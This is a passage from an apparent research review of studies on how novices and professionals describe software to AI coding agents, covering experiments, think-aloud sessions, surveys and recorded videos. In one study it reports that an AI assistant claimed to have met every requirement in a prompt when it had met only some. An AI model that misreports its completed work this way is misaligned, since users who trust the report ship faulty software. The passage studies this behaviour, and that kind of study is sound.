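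That experiment used terms such as "string" and "loop" in requests for single functions. It did not include words for parts of an interface, such as "dropdown" or "pop-up", which might save a student a long and unclear description. Knowing a term may also help someone notice what needs specifying. For example, a volunteer who has heard of "user roles" has a reason to ask who should have which role. An experiment that replaces words in finished prompts cannot measure that benefit.

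Other studies of programming background are too small to settle the question. Among 15 professional developers, *Prompt Coach* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.11 between years of experience and prompt quality, as graded by a language model. With a sample that small, the true correlation could be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive. Years of experience also don't measure the same thing as a knowledge test. A 2023 experiment by Jeuring, Groot and Keuning, cited by Thorgeirsson and colleagues, found a strong correlation between computational thinking and success at programming with a language model, but had only 19 participants.

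The ETH Zurich study also cannot show that teaching someone computer science would make them better at directing an agent. The students who scored highly may have been more patient, more interested in software or more used to testing it, and the researchers measured none of these. heise reports that computer science knowledge had "the greatest influence" on success, but adds that the study shows only a correlation. The study's results may also not extend to people who have never taken a course. The first few hours of instruction could matter more than anything students learn later, or very little.

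### A sample in place of an intention

As in the experiments with single functions, students did not have to think of the requirements themselves. The sample application defined what the software should do, and students could reopen it at any time to check every feature of their own version against it. Domain expertise could make little difference because the panel had favoured tasks that any student could grasp quickly. Its role is easier to see in logs of real sessions.

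Constraints also rarely came up, because each application was a single web page with no server. The scores therefore measure how well people can get an agent to reproduce behaviour they have seen. Even under these easier conditions, the average application earned less than half of the available marks.

A current agent would probably build the same applications faster and with fewer faults, which would help the students who ran out of time. It still could not add a feature that existed only in the sample if the student forgot to mention it.

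## Think-aloud studies of novices working with an agent

In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking while they work, and researchers record their speech along with the screen. The recordings can show what participants wanted at each step and why they stopped when they did. A score for the finished application does not show this, and a log of their messages shows only what they chose to type. Each session takes an hour or more to run and much longer to analyse, so these studies are small. In the most detailed one of a coding agent, the participants were students who already knew some programming.

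### A two-hour session

Geng, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, watched 19 students at a large North American university build a budgeting application in Replit. Replit runs in the browser and shows a chat beside a live preview of the application, hiding the code unless the user opens it. Nine students came from an introductory Java course and ten from an advanced software engineering course. Three of the introductory students said they had only basic programming skills. These three are the closest in the study to the food bank volunteer, but even they were taking a course that covers variables, conditions and recursion.

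Each session paired one student with one researcher on Zoom and began with 30 minutes of training. The student watched a six-minute video about Replit, saw the researcher demonstrate thinking aloud, and then practised using Replit and thinking aloud on a sample task. Without practice, people tend to go quiet when the work gets difficult. *Observing Without Doing* (2025), a think-aloud study of students who could use language models for C++ exercises, included a similar warm-up. Training also makes researchers less likely to mistake unfamiliarity with the platform for trouble describing software.

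Students had an hour from opening the task sheet to build a working web application where a user can set a monthly budget, divide it into categories such as food and rent, enter expenses, and compare spending with the plan. They could also use outside tools such as ChatGPT. The researcher recorded their screens and voices and took notes. In a 30-minute interview immediately afterwards, students reviewed what they had done and explained why.

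Researchers then turn the recordings into data by labelling each action, a step they call coding. Two of the researchers labelled one session from each course together and drew up a list of labels, such as testing an ordinary case, asking for a bug fix or reading code. Each then labelled the other 17 sessions alone, and they met to settle every difference.

This procedure, called negotiated agreement, catches mistakes and makes the coders clarify their definitions. But it gives no figure for how often the coders disagreed at first, like the 0.73 that Thorgeirsson and colleagues reported for their essay graders. Readers therefore can't tell how clear-cut the labels were.

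### What speech adds to a log

People sometimes voice an intention that they never type. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 adults use Operator and Manus, two general-purpose agents that can browse the web and produce documents. One participant asked for a slide deck about bats and received bat pictures with little text. He told the researchers that he knew little about bats and couldn't give a talk from photographs alone. He needed slides that would help a non-expert speak, but he hadn't typed that, so a log would contain only a request and a deck that fits it.

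What participants say aloud can also show why they accepted a result or kept waiting for one. Operator often froze without an error message when it got stuck. The same participant later said, "I didn't realize it was failing". In a log, his silence could be mistaken for patience or satisfaction.

Researchers do not always make full use of what participants say. Geng and colleagues counted what students did on screen and used the students' speech mainly to check the labels, so the figures are better evidence of what students did than of why they did it.

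### Limits of the method

Talking while working can change how people work. Someone who has to explain what she expects next may realise that she never told the agent, whereas alone she might not have put the expectation into words. Shome and colleagues' interviewer periodically asked participants what they thought was happening, what they expected next and how they judged the agent's progress, which may have made them more watchful than they would be at home.

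A laboratory task can also make people less careful, because the result won't affect them afterward. Shome and colleagues tried to counter this by choosing tasks with some personal stake, such as making slides that participants would be willing to present themselves. A budgeting application that a student will never use again has no such stake.

Like the materials in the earlier experiments, Geng and colleagues' task sheet supplied part of the specification. It listed expense categories and the comparison of spending with a plan, and students could use its four requirements as a checklist to decide when they had finished. They still had to decide some details themselves or leave them to the agent, such as whether to allow negative expenses and whether to keep the data after the user closes the page.

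The samples are small and not random. Geng and colleagues studied volunteers from one university, who may have been more confident or more interested in AI than their classmates. With nine people in a group, one unusual student can noticeably shift the average.

### Mostly testing and repair

Of the 1,830 actions that Geng and colleagues labelled, 64% were students interacting with the preview of their application and 21% were students writing prompts. Another 8% were for managing Replit, such as accepting a proposed change or returning to an earlier version. Only 7% involved reading or editing code and error logs. These are shares of actions, not time, and reading a file once can take longer than sending five short prompts.

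Of the 377 prompts, 61% were for debugging, meaning the student reported something broken. Requests to change secondary features, such as the layout or a spending graph, made up 17%, and requests to change core features made up 14%. Only 12 prompts asked the AI to explain something, and three asked for ideas. A separate count by tool totals 532 prompts. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the shares by purpose may leave some prompts out.

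Students therefore sent about twice as many messages about faults as about features. By that stage the specification had become a series of complaints about what the agent had built, and its quality depended on how well the student could describe a fault. One student described the work as "finding [bugs] myself" and reporting them to the agent.

The high share of debugging partly reflects Replit in 2025, which often left basic features broken. A current agent would probably leave fewer visible faults. Students might then have time for more thorough testing, or they might stop sooner.

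### Low-context prompts

Geng and colleagues called a debugging prompt "low-context" if it contained no error message, no steps leading to the failure, no reference to the code and no other relevant detail. One student, for example, wrote, "it's still not working." Such prompts made up a much larger share of the introductory students' messages than of the advanced students', a statistically significant difference.

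| | Introductory course (9 students) | Advanced course (10 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Low-context prompts, average share of a student's prompts | 28.9% | 8.4% |
| Students who referred to specific code or logs in a prompt | 1 | 7 |
| Students who read code or logs | 4 | 9 |
| Students who edited code or logs | 2 | 3 |
| Students who tested at least one edge case | 4 | 6 |

If the introductory students used about the same share of their prompts for debugging as the whole group did, nearly half of their bug reports were low-context. These students also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, so the average describes few of them well.

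The advanced students often wrote what Geng and colleagues call code-focused prompts. One pointed to line 118 of a file and asked, "are you passing the correct data into storage.createStorage?" This student had read the code, formed a theory about the fault and asked the agent to check it. Only one introductory student wrote such a prompt, and that student was one of two in the group who said they could build and debug intermediate programs.

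Geng and colleagues conclude that students need to learn computational ideas to communicate well with a coding agent. Their own labels suggest a simpler remedy for people who will never read code, which is to describe a failing case by saying what they did and what happened. This requires no technical knowledge. The food bank volunteer could write, "I picked the Saturday morning shift, typed my name and pressed the button, but my name isn't on the list." This tells the agent where to look and what should have happened. It's unclear how many introductory students wrote reports like this, because the paper compares the courses only on low-context and code-focused prompts.

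Geng and colleagues did not report how often each kind of prompt led to a repair, so the study also does not show how much harm low-context prompts did. One of their examples is "The buttons appear but they don't work at all", and a current agent that can open the page in a browser might find the dead buttons itself. The fault would be harder to find if every button worked but the page showed phone numbers to the wrong people. Nothing would look broken, so "it's still not working" would leave the agent to guess what the volunteer wanted. In Lucchetti and colleagues' experiment, students who were stuck often made a similar mistake by rewording a prompt without adding the missing clue.

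### What counted as working

The students tested their applications constantly but rarely tried edge cases. Of their 1,164 interactions with the preview, 1,067 tested an ordinary case, such as entering a normal expense and seeing whether the total changed. Only 26 (2.2%) tested something unusual or invalid, such as a negative number or an empty field, and nine of the 19 students never did this. The remaining 71 interactions were page reloads, usually made because Replit had lost track of data between pages and seldom to check whether entries had been saved.

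No student wrote or ran a unit test, a small automated check of one piece of code. Geng and colleagues suggest that many students kept running into faults in basic features, so trying unusual inputs never seemed worthwhile. Replit's design may also have contributed, since it shows users the running application and hides the code. Lack of teaching is an unlikely explanation, because even the introductory course required students to write test cases for their assignments.

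That design does seem to encourage people to try the program. Geng and colleagues cite a study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2024) in which beginners using an earlier kind of AI code generator ran the generated code only 60% of the time, and 13% submitted code without running it at all. A live preview lets users test the program with a click, but they still have to decide what to test.

The Replit students' actions suggest that they considered a feature done when the ordinary case worked on screen, though nobody asked them for their acceptance criteria. If the food bank volunteer tested her page this way, she would sign herself up for a shift, see her name appear and move on to the next feature. She would not discover what happens when a ninth person chooses a shift with eight places, or what a visitor sees without logging in.

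Participants in another study, including those with more expertise, also judged results mainly by eye. In *Vibe Coding for Visualization Implementation*, Sun, Wen and colleagues (2026) observed 16 people recreating charts with AI tools of their choice, then interviewed them. All had used such tools before. Half were new to D3, the code library for drawing the charts, and half had completed a substantial project with it. The researchers showed them the target charts but blocked copying and screenshots, so participants had to describe what they saw.

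Both groups usually wrote a long first prompt to get a version they could run and look at. Most participants then judged the chart by viewing and interacting with it. Only three read the AI's written replies, and several participants said they looked at the code only after repeated failures or when a change affected several files. The groups differed more in how they repaired faults. The D3 experts fixed some of the code themselves, especially when the AI got stuck, while the others rarely did and kept rewriting their prompts.

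Sun and colleagues' participants reported two faults that are easy to miss. Sometimes the AI carried out the latest request but broke a constraint from an earlier one, which someone who checks only the newest change will miss. When a prompt contained several requirements, the AI often met only some of them and then reported that it had met them all, so someone who trusts the report won't notice the omissions.

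In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) give examples of faults that survive an ordinary check. They had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and the commercial platform Lovable each build four web applications from the same scripted series of requests. They compared the results with expectations they had written beforehand and found 23 distinct failures. Some of these would be obvious in normal use, such as an image gallery that opened a different picture from the one the user clicked.

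Other failures appeared only under particular conditions. All three galleries recorded a favourite picture by its position in the list, so after a reload the saved favourites pointed to different pictures. In the scheduling application, all three systems had followed a rule that each speaker could take only one slot, but dropped it after a later request allowed several speakers per slot. The schedule still looked normal, and only someone who tried to book the same speaker twice would have noticed. The volunteer's limit of eight people per shift could disappear in the same way when she asks for an unrelated improvement to the sign-up form.

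Vir and colleagues used no human participants, so their study can't show how often novices would miss these faults. The Replit students' behaviour suggests that many would, since they rarely reloaded a page to check what it had saved or tried an input that the application should reject.

### Starting again

Four of the 19 Replit students, two from each course, abandoned their project and started a new one after trying to repair the original by prompting. Three wanted a simpler exchange with the agent. One of them had "asked the Replit to do way too many things" and could no longer tell where a problem came from. Another decided to continue "one task at a time". The fourth, an advanced student, kept the original request and added a sentence asking for the web framework Flask, which the student knew better, instead of React.

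Geng and colleagues interpret these restarts as a sign that students understood the limits of fixing problems by prompting. Restarting can also lose part of the specification, because anything the student explained in later messages is gone unless they include it in the new request. Replit saves earlier versions of each project, so students could have undone a bad change without losing everything, but the whole group restored an earlier version only seven times.

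Several of Shome and colleagues' participants also thought it quicker to start over than to ask for corrections. One felt that Manus took longer to remove a block of text from a slide than to create the other seven slides. Starting over on a slide deck does little harm. Once an application has real users and stored records, though, starting over could put those records at risk, and the volunteer may not know that they are separate from the page she wants to replace.

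### How lay users state a task

Research on lay users and language models started with prompts for chatbots and similar systems. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) studied how people without AI expertise design prompts. According to Geng and colleagues, the participants included few examples or relevant details in their prompts and drew broad conclusions about the system's abilities after too little testing.

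Shome and colleagues studied novices working with an agent. They point out that a poor prompt does more harm with an agent than with a chatbot, because the agent may take irreversible actions before the user notices the misunderstanding.

Shome and colleagues' 31 participants were aged 18 to over 65. Most used AI chatbots daily, but none had used an agent of this kind before. Each participant had 20 minutes for each of two tasks from a set of three: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. None of the tasks involved building software, and Shome and colleagues did not report the participants' programming experience. The study is therefore evidence about how people delegate work to an agent, and only indirectly about how they specify an application.

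Participants didn't know how much to say at the start. Some believed they had to divide the task into steps, so they sent only the first one. The agent mistook that step for the whole task and started work, which left them feeling trapped. Others tried to prevent mistakes with a very detailed opening message. One said that you have to "make sure that your initial prompt is perfect". The same person was surprised to receive a researched and organised slide deck without providing any source material. From a few experiences like these, participants formed an idea of what the agent needed, but it remained incomplete and specific to the task.

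Some requests had gaps because people found their preferences hard to put into words. Many wanted to choose their own flights because their decision depended on a combination of frequent-flyer miles, stops and departure times. Others wanted "better images" on their slides but did not think they could explain what would make an image better. People can often recognise a good result even when they can't describe it in advance, so an agent may learn more by offering two or three options than by asking for a rule.

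Other gaps involved facts that nobody had thought to mention. As one participant put it, "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". Another complained that the agent never asked whether he wanted one bed or two, or a room overlooking the pool. He could easily have answered both questions, and Shome and colleagues found that the agent's failure to ask added to his distrust of it.

Participants also sometimes held back corrections. Manus accepts new messages while it works, but some people missed the notice about this, and others worried that a message would disrupt the agent or erase its progress. Users who tend to add restrictions last, as Miller's students did, may therefore not mention a constraint until the agent has finished.

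### How lay users judge the result

Shome and colleagues' participants generally completed their tasks, which the researchers had chosen because they were simple, and praised the agents even when something went wrong. Fourteen of the 31 met at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a suspected bot. Operator often got stuck this way while trying to reach online slide-making software, but the people who made slides with it still rated it about 70 out of 100 on average on a standard usability questionnaire. Manus scored about 91 on the same task. The novelty of using an agent may have raised both scores.

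Several participants praised the agents' output as comprehensive and detailed. Detail is easy to see, but it does not show that a result is correct. One participant found that Manus had recommended courses that did not exist. Others became suspicious when a figure conflicted with their expectations or seemed too good to be true, because they already knew roughly what a flight or a course should cost. A novice has no similar expectation about where an application stores its data or who can read it.

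Many people also failed to recognise errors or misjudged their cause. When Operator stopped making progress, they blamed incompatible websites, their computers' security settings or their own mistakes. Feldman and Anderson's non-programmers had similarly blamed themselves. A person who thinks she caused the fault may rewrite a request that was already clear, when it would be better to tell the agent that it is stuck.

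The agents' progress reports did not solve this problem. Some participants wanted regular updates and others wanted only the finished product, but people in both groups found the logs hard to follow because the important steps were buried among routine ones. The agents also used unfamiliar tools. One participant was surprised that Manus wrote her slides in HTML, the language of web pages. Many users who don't recognise the method will check only whether the slides look right.

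### Adults who have never programmed

As of 2026, few think-aloud studies have observed adults without a programming background directing a coding agent. The closest, *Managing Uncertainty in Teacher Vibe Coding* (Lin and Zou, 2026), compared trainee teachers, practising teachers and expert developers. All three groups moved between framing the problem, developing the software and verifying it, but they reduced uncertainty in different ways. The trainees relied on principles of teaching, and the practising teachers started from problems in their daily work. The developers narrowed the requirements, divided the software into parts they could test separately, and automated the tests.

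The teachers mostly worked on the goal, while the developers added constraints and acceptance criteria. This fits the example of the food bank volunteer, who knows why the page is needed and which problems it should solve but has never learned to turn that knowledge into a test. It also suggests that practising teachers may think of requirements a developer would miss. Lin and Zou describe the two kinds of expertise as complementary.

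A few other studies involved people more like the volunteer but did not record their thoughts as they worked. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes how one non-programmer built an application for managing school trips. She wrote a specification in Romanian, had Google's tool build the application, then tested it and had the tool correct the faults. She was no longer a complete beginner with AI, since she had just finished a course in which she made more than 20 smaller projects. A follow-up paper, *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026), reports that testing and correction continued until its authors were satisfied or were sure that the tool could not deliver everything they wanted.

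This stopping rule is more demanding than stopping after one successful click, but it still depends on which faults the tester thinks to look for. A written specification can help because the tester can go through it line by line instead of relying on memory, though it won't cover requirements she never wrote down.

A ready-made example can hide that difficulty. *Code for All* (2026), a study of a vibe coding hackathon, reports that a team with no coding experience completed a working web application that closely resembled the example from the introductory workshop. Beginners can therefore get an agent to build something that works, but in this case the workshop had already supplied much of the idea and structure.

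He, Liang and Liang (2026), in *AppLooper*, asked 30 people to act as application owners, who try out an application and decide whether to release it. Each person compared two applications that AI agents had built from the same initial requirements. One system used additional agents to simulate users, test each version and check it against the owner's stated wishes. It also showed participants which comments had led to which changes. At release, 16 participants trusted this system's application more, 3 trusted the other more, and the rest reported no difference.

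In their written answers, participants considered whether the extra features met their needs and whether they could see progress and changes while they waited. These are sensible criteria, but trust does not measure correctness. He and colleagues cite a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which people supervised computer-use agents. A display that linked the requirements to the agent's assumptions and actions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not clearly improve the overall accuracy of their judgments.

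## Interviews, surveys and recorded videos

Surveys and interviews can reach people whom researchers never watch at work, including adults who have never taken a programming course. However, their answers depend on what they remember and how they want to appear. Public videos show people working, but only those who chose to share it.

Little of this literature compares novices with experts. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 266 sources dated up to 9 September 2026, of which 190 came from outside peer-reviewed outlets, including blog posts, preprints and videos. One author labelled every source and a second checked samples of the labels. Of the 144 sources that described users or tasks, 112 discussed vibe coding for novices or non-programmers, and 76 discussed it for experts who want to work faster. These counts record which users each source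 discussed but not whether it compared the two groups, so the review reports no finding on how they differ. It classes only ten of the 266 sources as experiments or user studies.

### A survey of three experience groups

*From Prompting to Verification*, a survey by Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), does make the comparison. They used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit 162 people who said they vibe code. Respondents chose the description that fitted them best, which gave three groups of 54. Non-developers had no formal programming training or professional experience. Novices had completed tutorials, coursework or small projects, so they are more like the students in the earlier experiments than like the food bank volunteer. Professionals had written, maintained or reviewed code for a job or for research.

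The groups overlap. Of the 96 respondents who had also answered the same question four weeks earlier, 25 had chosen a different group then. Only 46% of the non-developers said they never code without AI, which implies that more than half do some programming themselves. The survey accepted only people who reported vibe coding, so it probably missed many who had tried it and given up.

Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers based the statements on themes from their earlier review of blogs, forums and technical reports.

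| Median agreement that the respondent... | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| can build software that would otherwise be out of reach | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| uses vibe coding to learn new languages or frameworks | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| leaves most or all of the code to the AI | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| gives the AI detailed context, such as data or examples | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| defines tests or checks before or while prompting | 4 | 4 | 4 |
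| sends another prompt after an error instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| sometimes gives up on debugging because the code makes no sense to them | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Non-developers mainly valued being able to build something at all. About 65% of them used vibe coding for hobbies and 28% for work, compared with 35% and 69% of professionals. Still, 17% of the non-developers said they had used it for production tasks at work, where a missing constraint can affect other people.

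Non-developers reported leaving more to the AI and giving it less context than either of the other groups. Professionals were more likely than non-developers to say they refine the code through back-and-forth with the AI. The survey suggests that non-developers commonly provide no examples or files. This leaves the AI more to guess, and non-developers are the least able to spot a wrong guess in the code.

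All three groups reported similar experiences. They agreed that they usually need several prompts to get a usable result and that AI-generated code can look correct but behave incorrectly. They also tended to agree that such code is useful for prototypes but often flawed. With 54 people in each group, the survey could reliably detect only medium or large differences, so similar answers don't prove that the groups' experiences are the same. The differences it did find were modest, with experience group accounting for at most 11% of the variation in answers to any statement.

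### Stated concern and reported checking

Respondents differed more in how often they said they check the code. About 45% of professionals said they always check it before use, and the only respondents who said they never check it were non-developers. Fawzy and colleagues describe a "perception–action gap", in which people at every level know that AI-generated code may be faulty, but less experienced people are less able to do anything about it. They offer this as an interpretation for later studies to test, because they did not observe anyone working.

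Some of the answers don't fit that account. All three groups agreed, to about the same extent, that they carefully test or review code before using it and that they define tests or checks when prompting. Taken literally, these answers would mean that non-developers state acceptance criteria as readily as professionals do, which is hard to believe when the Replit students, who had some training, rarely tried an unusual input. "Checks" may mean automated tests to a professional and opening the page to a non-developer. The volunteer could also know that AI-generated code is often fragile and still not think to log out and look for phone numbers.

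A follow-up analysis suggests that coding practice matters more than experience group. After the researchers controlled for how many hours a week respondents vibe code, how long they have done so and how much they code without it, experience group no longer predicted how respondents handled errors or how often they checked code. Those who coded more on their own checked more often and were less likely to send another prompt instead of debugging. However, the amount of independent coding is a large part of what separates non-developers from professionals, so this result does not mean that experience is unimportant.

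Most respondents used ChatGPT. Among the non-developers, 78% named it, 6% named Claude and 2% named Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Many of their answers probably describe asking a chatbot for code, where the person has to run the code and report any errors back, so these answers may not apply to coding agents.

### From never opening a file to reading the code

Public recordings offer a partial check on such answers. Chou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Building Software by Rolling the Dice*, analysed 20 YouTube videos using grounded theory, a method in which researchers build categories by repeatedly comparing cases in the data instead of testing an existing theory. Seven videos showed coding sessions, which totalled about 16 hours and included 254 prompts. In the other 13, people gave their opinions of vibe coding. Four of the researchers labelled the material and adopted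 a new label only if all four agreed.

The team searched for "Vibe Coding" and later added "no experience" and "0 experience" to find more beginners, but only two of the seven people who recorded sessions were not professional programmers. The team excluded advertisements and videos in languages other than English. The sample also leaves out people who build software without filming it, and some of those who did film were performing for viewers. One professional announced that he was "full out vibe coding" and accepted every change without reading it.

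At one extreme, a streamer without a professional programming background worked in Claude Code for almost five hours, never opened a file, and turned on a setting that let the agent run commands without asking permission. At the other, a professional inspected the results of 28 of his 54 prompts and tried combinations of options after adding a feature.

The streamers worried more about vague meaning than about spelling. Several sent prompts full of typing or transcription errors and expected the AI to cope. One professional, however, added the word "properly" to a request for passing tests because he feared the AI would write tests that could never fail. This tightened the acceptance criterion, but he knew to do it only because he understood how a test can pass without checking anything.

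People with less relevant knowledge sometimes specified the wrong thing, and an agent that follows such instructions exactly can still produce the wrong software. The streamer who never opened a file hit a bug caused by two operations running at the same time, and proposed adding delays. A programmer would normally make one operation wait for the other to finish. In an opinion video, a non-programmer recalled thinking he was building a mobile app, then discovering that "apparently, this is a website."

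The streamers also lost track of their own specifications. One asked for a grid of 30 by 30 by 30 tiles and later wanted to know why there was no 20 by 20 by 20 grid. Others searched old chats to find what they had already told the AI. A few people kept a written file of progress or instructions for this reason. Such a file would also help a volunteer who can't remember whether she sent the AI her rule about phone numbers.

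### Rolling the dice

After a failure, some streamers asked again and hoped for a better result. Chou and colleagues call this "rolling the dice" and count a prompt as a roll if it repeats an earlier aim without adding information, such as by rewording the request, pasting an identical error message or rejecting a result without giving a reason. Rolls made up nearly 40% of prompts for two streamers and typically less than 20% for the others.

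The streamer who never opened a file sent 31 error messages in a row over about an hour, with no other explanation. When one contained an unfamiliar term, the streamer envied senior developers, who would recognise it at once. The other frequent roller was a professional programmer, but he also repeated himself while making a three-dimensional game. He said that he didn't know enough about game engines to tell the AI what to do.

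Chou and colleagues link repeated prompts to heavy reliance on AI, but they used repetition to decide who counted as heavily reliant, which largely guarantees the link. Whether people read the code is a more independent measure. Three of the seven streamers never read it, including the two who often repeated prompts. The third was not a professional programmer but had a background suited to the project, repeated far fewer prompts, and could point the AI to the right files. Knowing how a project fits together may help people write informative prompts even if they don't read the code, though the evidence for this is a single person.

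Repeating a prompt can help, since the model may write different code the second time, as it did in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. A current agent can read the error messages itself, which would remove much of the copying and pasting.

### Learning to write fuller prompts in a day

*Can you feel the vibes?* (Gama, Calegario and colleagues, 2025) describes a nine-hour vibe coding hackathon where beginners worked in teams and under limits on how often they could make requests. The researchers ran the event at a Brazilian public university for 31 undergraduates in nine teams. They observed the teams, collected 27 exit surveys and interviewed ten students. Two researchers selected and labelled 294 quotations from the interviews, ChatGPT grouped the labels, and a researcher checked the groups.

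Unlike the volunteer, most of the students came from computing. Only four of the 27 survey respondents did not, although 11 considered themselves inexperienced or very inexperienced compared with their peers. The room was too small for everyone who registered, so 50 students were selected, and 19 of them did not come. Gama and colleagues call their work an experience report and do not claim that its findings apply elsewhere.

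Several students said they had learned to put more into each request. One recalled that after some errors her team started "writing more in each one". Another team had only ten credits for the app builder Lovable, so it waited until it could include as much as possible in a single prompt. Another student learned the names of parts of a page, such as "card" and "footer", by seeing them in use. Some teams wrote prompts together in a shared document or asked ChatGPT to improve a prompt before sending it to another tool. When time was short late in the day, one team "threw things at the AI and problems started".

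These accounts suggest that a cost for each request can push beginners to plan. The researchers did not compare the prompts with the results, so the accounts don't show that fuller prompts produced better software. Of the 27 respondents, 19 said their application mostly or completely worked and 22 reported a small or moderate number of bugs, but no one outside the teams tested these claims.

### How professionals plan and limit the work

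People who build software for a living describe similar habits but give clearer reasons for them. In *Vibe Coding in Product Teams*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 designers, engineers, managers, researchers and founders for an hour each. They chose them from 50 people who answered a questionnaire, and all had used at least one AI coding tool for professional work or a substantial side project. Five researchers sorted interview excerpts into categories they had drawn up in advance, then grouped 617 excerpts into themes. The sample leaves out people like the volunteer, who has no product team or developer to help.

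The interviewees advised against broad requests. One compared them to asking for a glass of water and getting the shape of a glass made from brick or wood. He would first describe the water, then how much of it, then the glass and its shape. Others asked for one small change at a time and went back a step if it failed, because the AI could leave out part of a larger request. They also attached screenshots or highlighted the part they wanted to change, so they didn't have to name it.

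Careful requests did not prevent every problem. One interviewee complained of "random components I never asked for", which he had to remove. Another said that the AI forgot the intended outcome and his earlier instructions, so he had to keep reminding it. A product manager was satisfied with how his prototype looked but would not release it to a large audience because it had not had a security check or code review. A novice who judges by appearance might release it without either.

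Experienced developers using coding agents kept even tighter control. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers work on tasks they chose themselves and surveyed another 99. All reported at least three years of professional experience. Two of the researchers labelled the recordings and survey answers, discussing new labels until they agreed. The team found the survey respondents through AI-related projects on GitHub, so sceptics are probably underrepresented. Of the 99 respondents, 97 were men.

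Eleven of the 13 observed developers were planning or building new features. All 11 wrote a plan, revised one the agent had drafted, or had the agent polish their own. Most developers in the study said prompts need clear context and explicit instructions. One wrote a long prompt covering several kinds of context and then told the agent to "do just step 1". He had specified the whole task but limited the agent to a small part of it, so he could catch a misunderstanding before it affected the rest.

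The nine developers who delegated coding to an agent in their own field reviewed every change it made. Three others, working on unfamiliar tasks, let the agent lead the coding and did not always read the result. They still monitored its decisions, and two of them refused software packages the agent proposed installing. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong as a description of all professionals, especially since some professionals in Chou and colleagues' videos accepted everything. However, those professionals were streaming to entertain an audience, while many of the observed developers were working on software for their jobs.

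A novice can copy some of these habits. The volunteer can ask for a plan in plain language, correct it and let the agent carry out only the first step, but she can't judge whether a software package is safe or whether a change to the code fits the rest of the project.

### Specifying first or exploring

The studies disagree about whether a vague first request is a defect. It may lead the agent in the wrong direction, but it may also be a reasonable way for people to discover what they want.

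Several product-team interviewees thought it helped to work on a request before sending it. Breaking the idea into parts forced them to state assumptions and constraints they had not noticed. One person in the opinion videos similarly argued for writing a detailed requirements document, because it meant fewer corrections later.

An early guess can also affect the code built after it. Sarkar and Drosos call this "context momentum" and give the example of a user building an exchange rate application. He wanted historical rates for a range of dates but didn't mention the range. The AI let him choose only a single date, and he accepted that. When he later asked explicitly for a range in another part of the application, the new code still fetched only one date. He blamed the earlier single-date design, and Sarkar and Drosos think he was probably right, though one example can't rule out an unrelated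 mistake by the model.

People can also settle too early on the first result. All seven streamers in Chou and colleagues' study refined the first result instead of asking for alternatives. At the hackathon, about 40% of survey respondents agreed that they had generated and reworked only one idea. One product-team interviewee warned that a decent first result makes it easy to skip the harder exploration that leads to better ideas. Time limits at the hackathon and the audience for the videos may partly explain this behavior.

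The argument for exploring is that people often can't say what they want until they see something. Sarkar and Drosos chose five of 35 recordings for close analysis, favouring realistic projects in which the programmer thought aloud. They divided the videos between them and took notes under agreed headings, such as goals, prompting and trust. They dropped a planned comparison with non-programmers because none appeared in the sessions.

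In all of these videos, the programmers' ideas grew beyond their original plans. One realised only while testing a chat application that it needed a stop button. Another removed a feature the AI had added and noticed there was no login button. A third, trying to describe a way of matching players on her gaming website, wondered how the AI could give her what she wanted "if I don't even know".

They also mixed vague and detailed requests on purpose. One programmer began with what he called "very dumb questions" and added detail only if the AI misinterpreted them. The creator of an animated diagram gave exact instructions for the arrows but mentioned a colour theme without describing it.

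A detailed plan does not remove the need to explore. One of Chou and colleagues' streamers worked out detailed requirements with the AI before starting, but changed the interface and added game rules after seeing the result. A non-programmer in an opinion video had heard the advice to write a perfect plan but found "so many things that you don't think about" until the AI has to build them. Li and colleagues' interviewees likewise valued early prototypes, which let them test whether the steps of an application made sense before polishing its appearance.

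None of these studies compared the finished software of people who began vaguely with that of people who began with a plan. The best examples of productive exploration also come from experienced programmers, who could read the code, undo a bad decision or fix it by hand. Novices who start just as vaguely may be unable to recover from their first wrong decision. But they may also gain the most from seeing a working version, because they have less experience to help them imagine one.

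The answer probably depends on what the request leaves out. If the volunteer doesn't mention the layout of the sign-up page, she will see the agent's guess as soon as the page opens and can easily change it. Seeing the list of shifts may even give her the idea of a waiting list. But she may not notice if the agent breaks an unstated rule about phone numbers, and she may not be able to undo a change to the existing records. So she has good reason to state her rules about both before the agent starts, even if the rest of the request is vague.

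The volunteer can also explore more safely by leaving out real information. One programmer in Sarkar and Drosos's study told the AI not to connect the payment service yet and to use "dummy data" for the design. She could likewise ask for a trial page, separate from the live site, with invented names and phone numbers. A wrong guess would then not expose anyone's personal details, and she could try several versions before deciding what the real page should do.

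## Logs of real sessions with coding agents

A session log records what a person typed, what the agent replied and usually which files and commands it used. Nobody assigned the task or supplied a sample to copy, so logs show requests that people made for their own reasons. However, researchers who have only a log cannot ask users what they wanted and have no correct answer to compare the result with. They also have too many sessions to read, so they use language models to label the sessions, then check the labels in various ways.

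### Who makes the decisions

The largest study of this kind is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It excludes automated runs and sessions inside other companies' code editors. About 56% of the sessions consisted of writing, fixing or testing code, and the rest included running software, planning, analysing data and writing documents. To protect privacy, a Claude model read the transcripts, and the researchers saw only totals across many users.

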